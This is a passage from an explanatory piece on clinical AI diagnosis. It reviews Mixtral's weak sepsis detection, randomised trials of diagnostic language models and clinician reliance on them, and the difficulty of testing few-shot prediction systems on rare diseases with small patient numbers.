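The language model, Mixtral, did much worse when the researchers asked it directly whether a patient had sepsis. In earlier records, this version of the system detected 34.4% of cases with a precision of 35.1%. A second opinion from a language model is therefore not always a good way to settle doubtful cases, though current models are far more capable than Mixtral and might do better.

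### From these studies to a few-shot model

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models for diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. Written cases leave out much of what happens on a ward, where a clinician can examine the patient again, ask a colleague or wait for a test. Errors were also unusually common in the trials. In the Pakistani trial, half of one group's recommendations contained deliberate errors, and in Jabbour and colleagues' trial, half of the AI-assisted patients had a marked prediction. If errors were rarer, clinicians might become less watchful, or they might be right to trust the model more.

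*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, found no detectable difference between the notes of physicians with and without a chatbot's help. This is some evidence that physicians don't simply copy what a language model writes, but the trial didn't test what they do when the chatbot's advice is wrong.

No published study seems to have evaluated a few-shot prediction system in routine clinical use. NYUTron had 392,336 labelled notes for readmission, and COMPOSER's developers had records of 515,720 patients. COMPOSER could detect unfamiliar patients because it had so many others to compare them with. A hospital with 48 positive cases would know much less about what a typical patient with the disease looks like, so it might label too many patients indeterminate or miss the unusual ones.

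The trials of warnings and deferral messages didn't focus on rare diseases either, so the argument that signals help most for those diseases is still untested. A single hospital would struggle to test it. A simple randomised comparison needs about 300 patients with the disease in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed cases from 31% to 42%, as in the respiratory trial. Stanford's benchmark has 69 patients with celiac disease in total.
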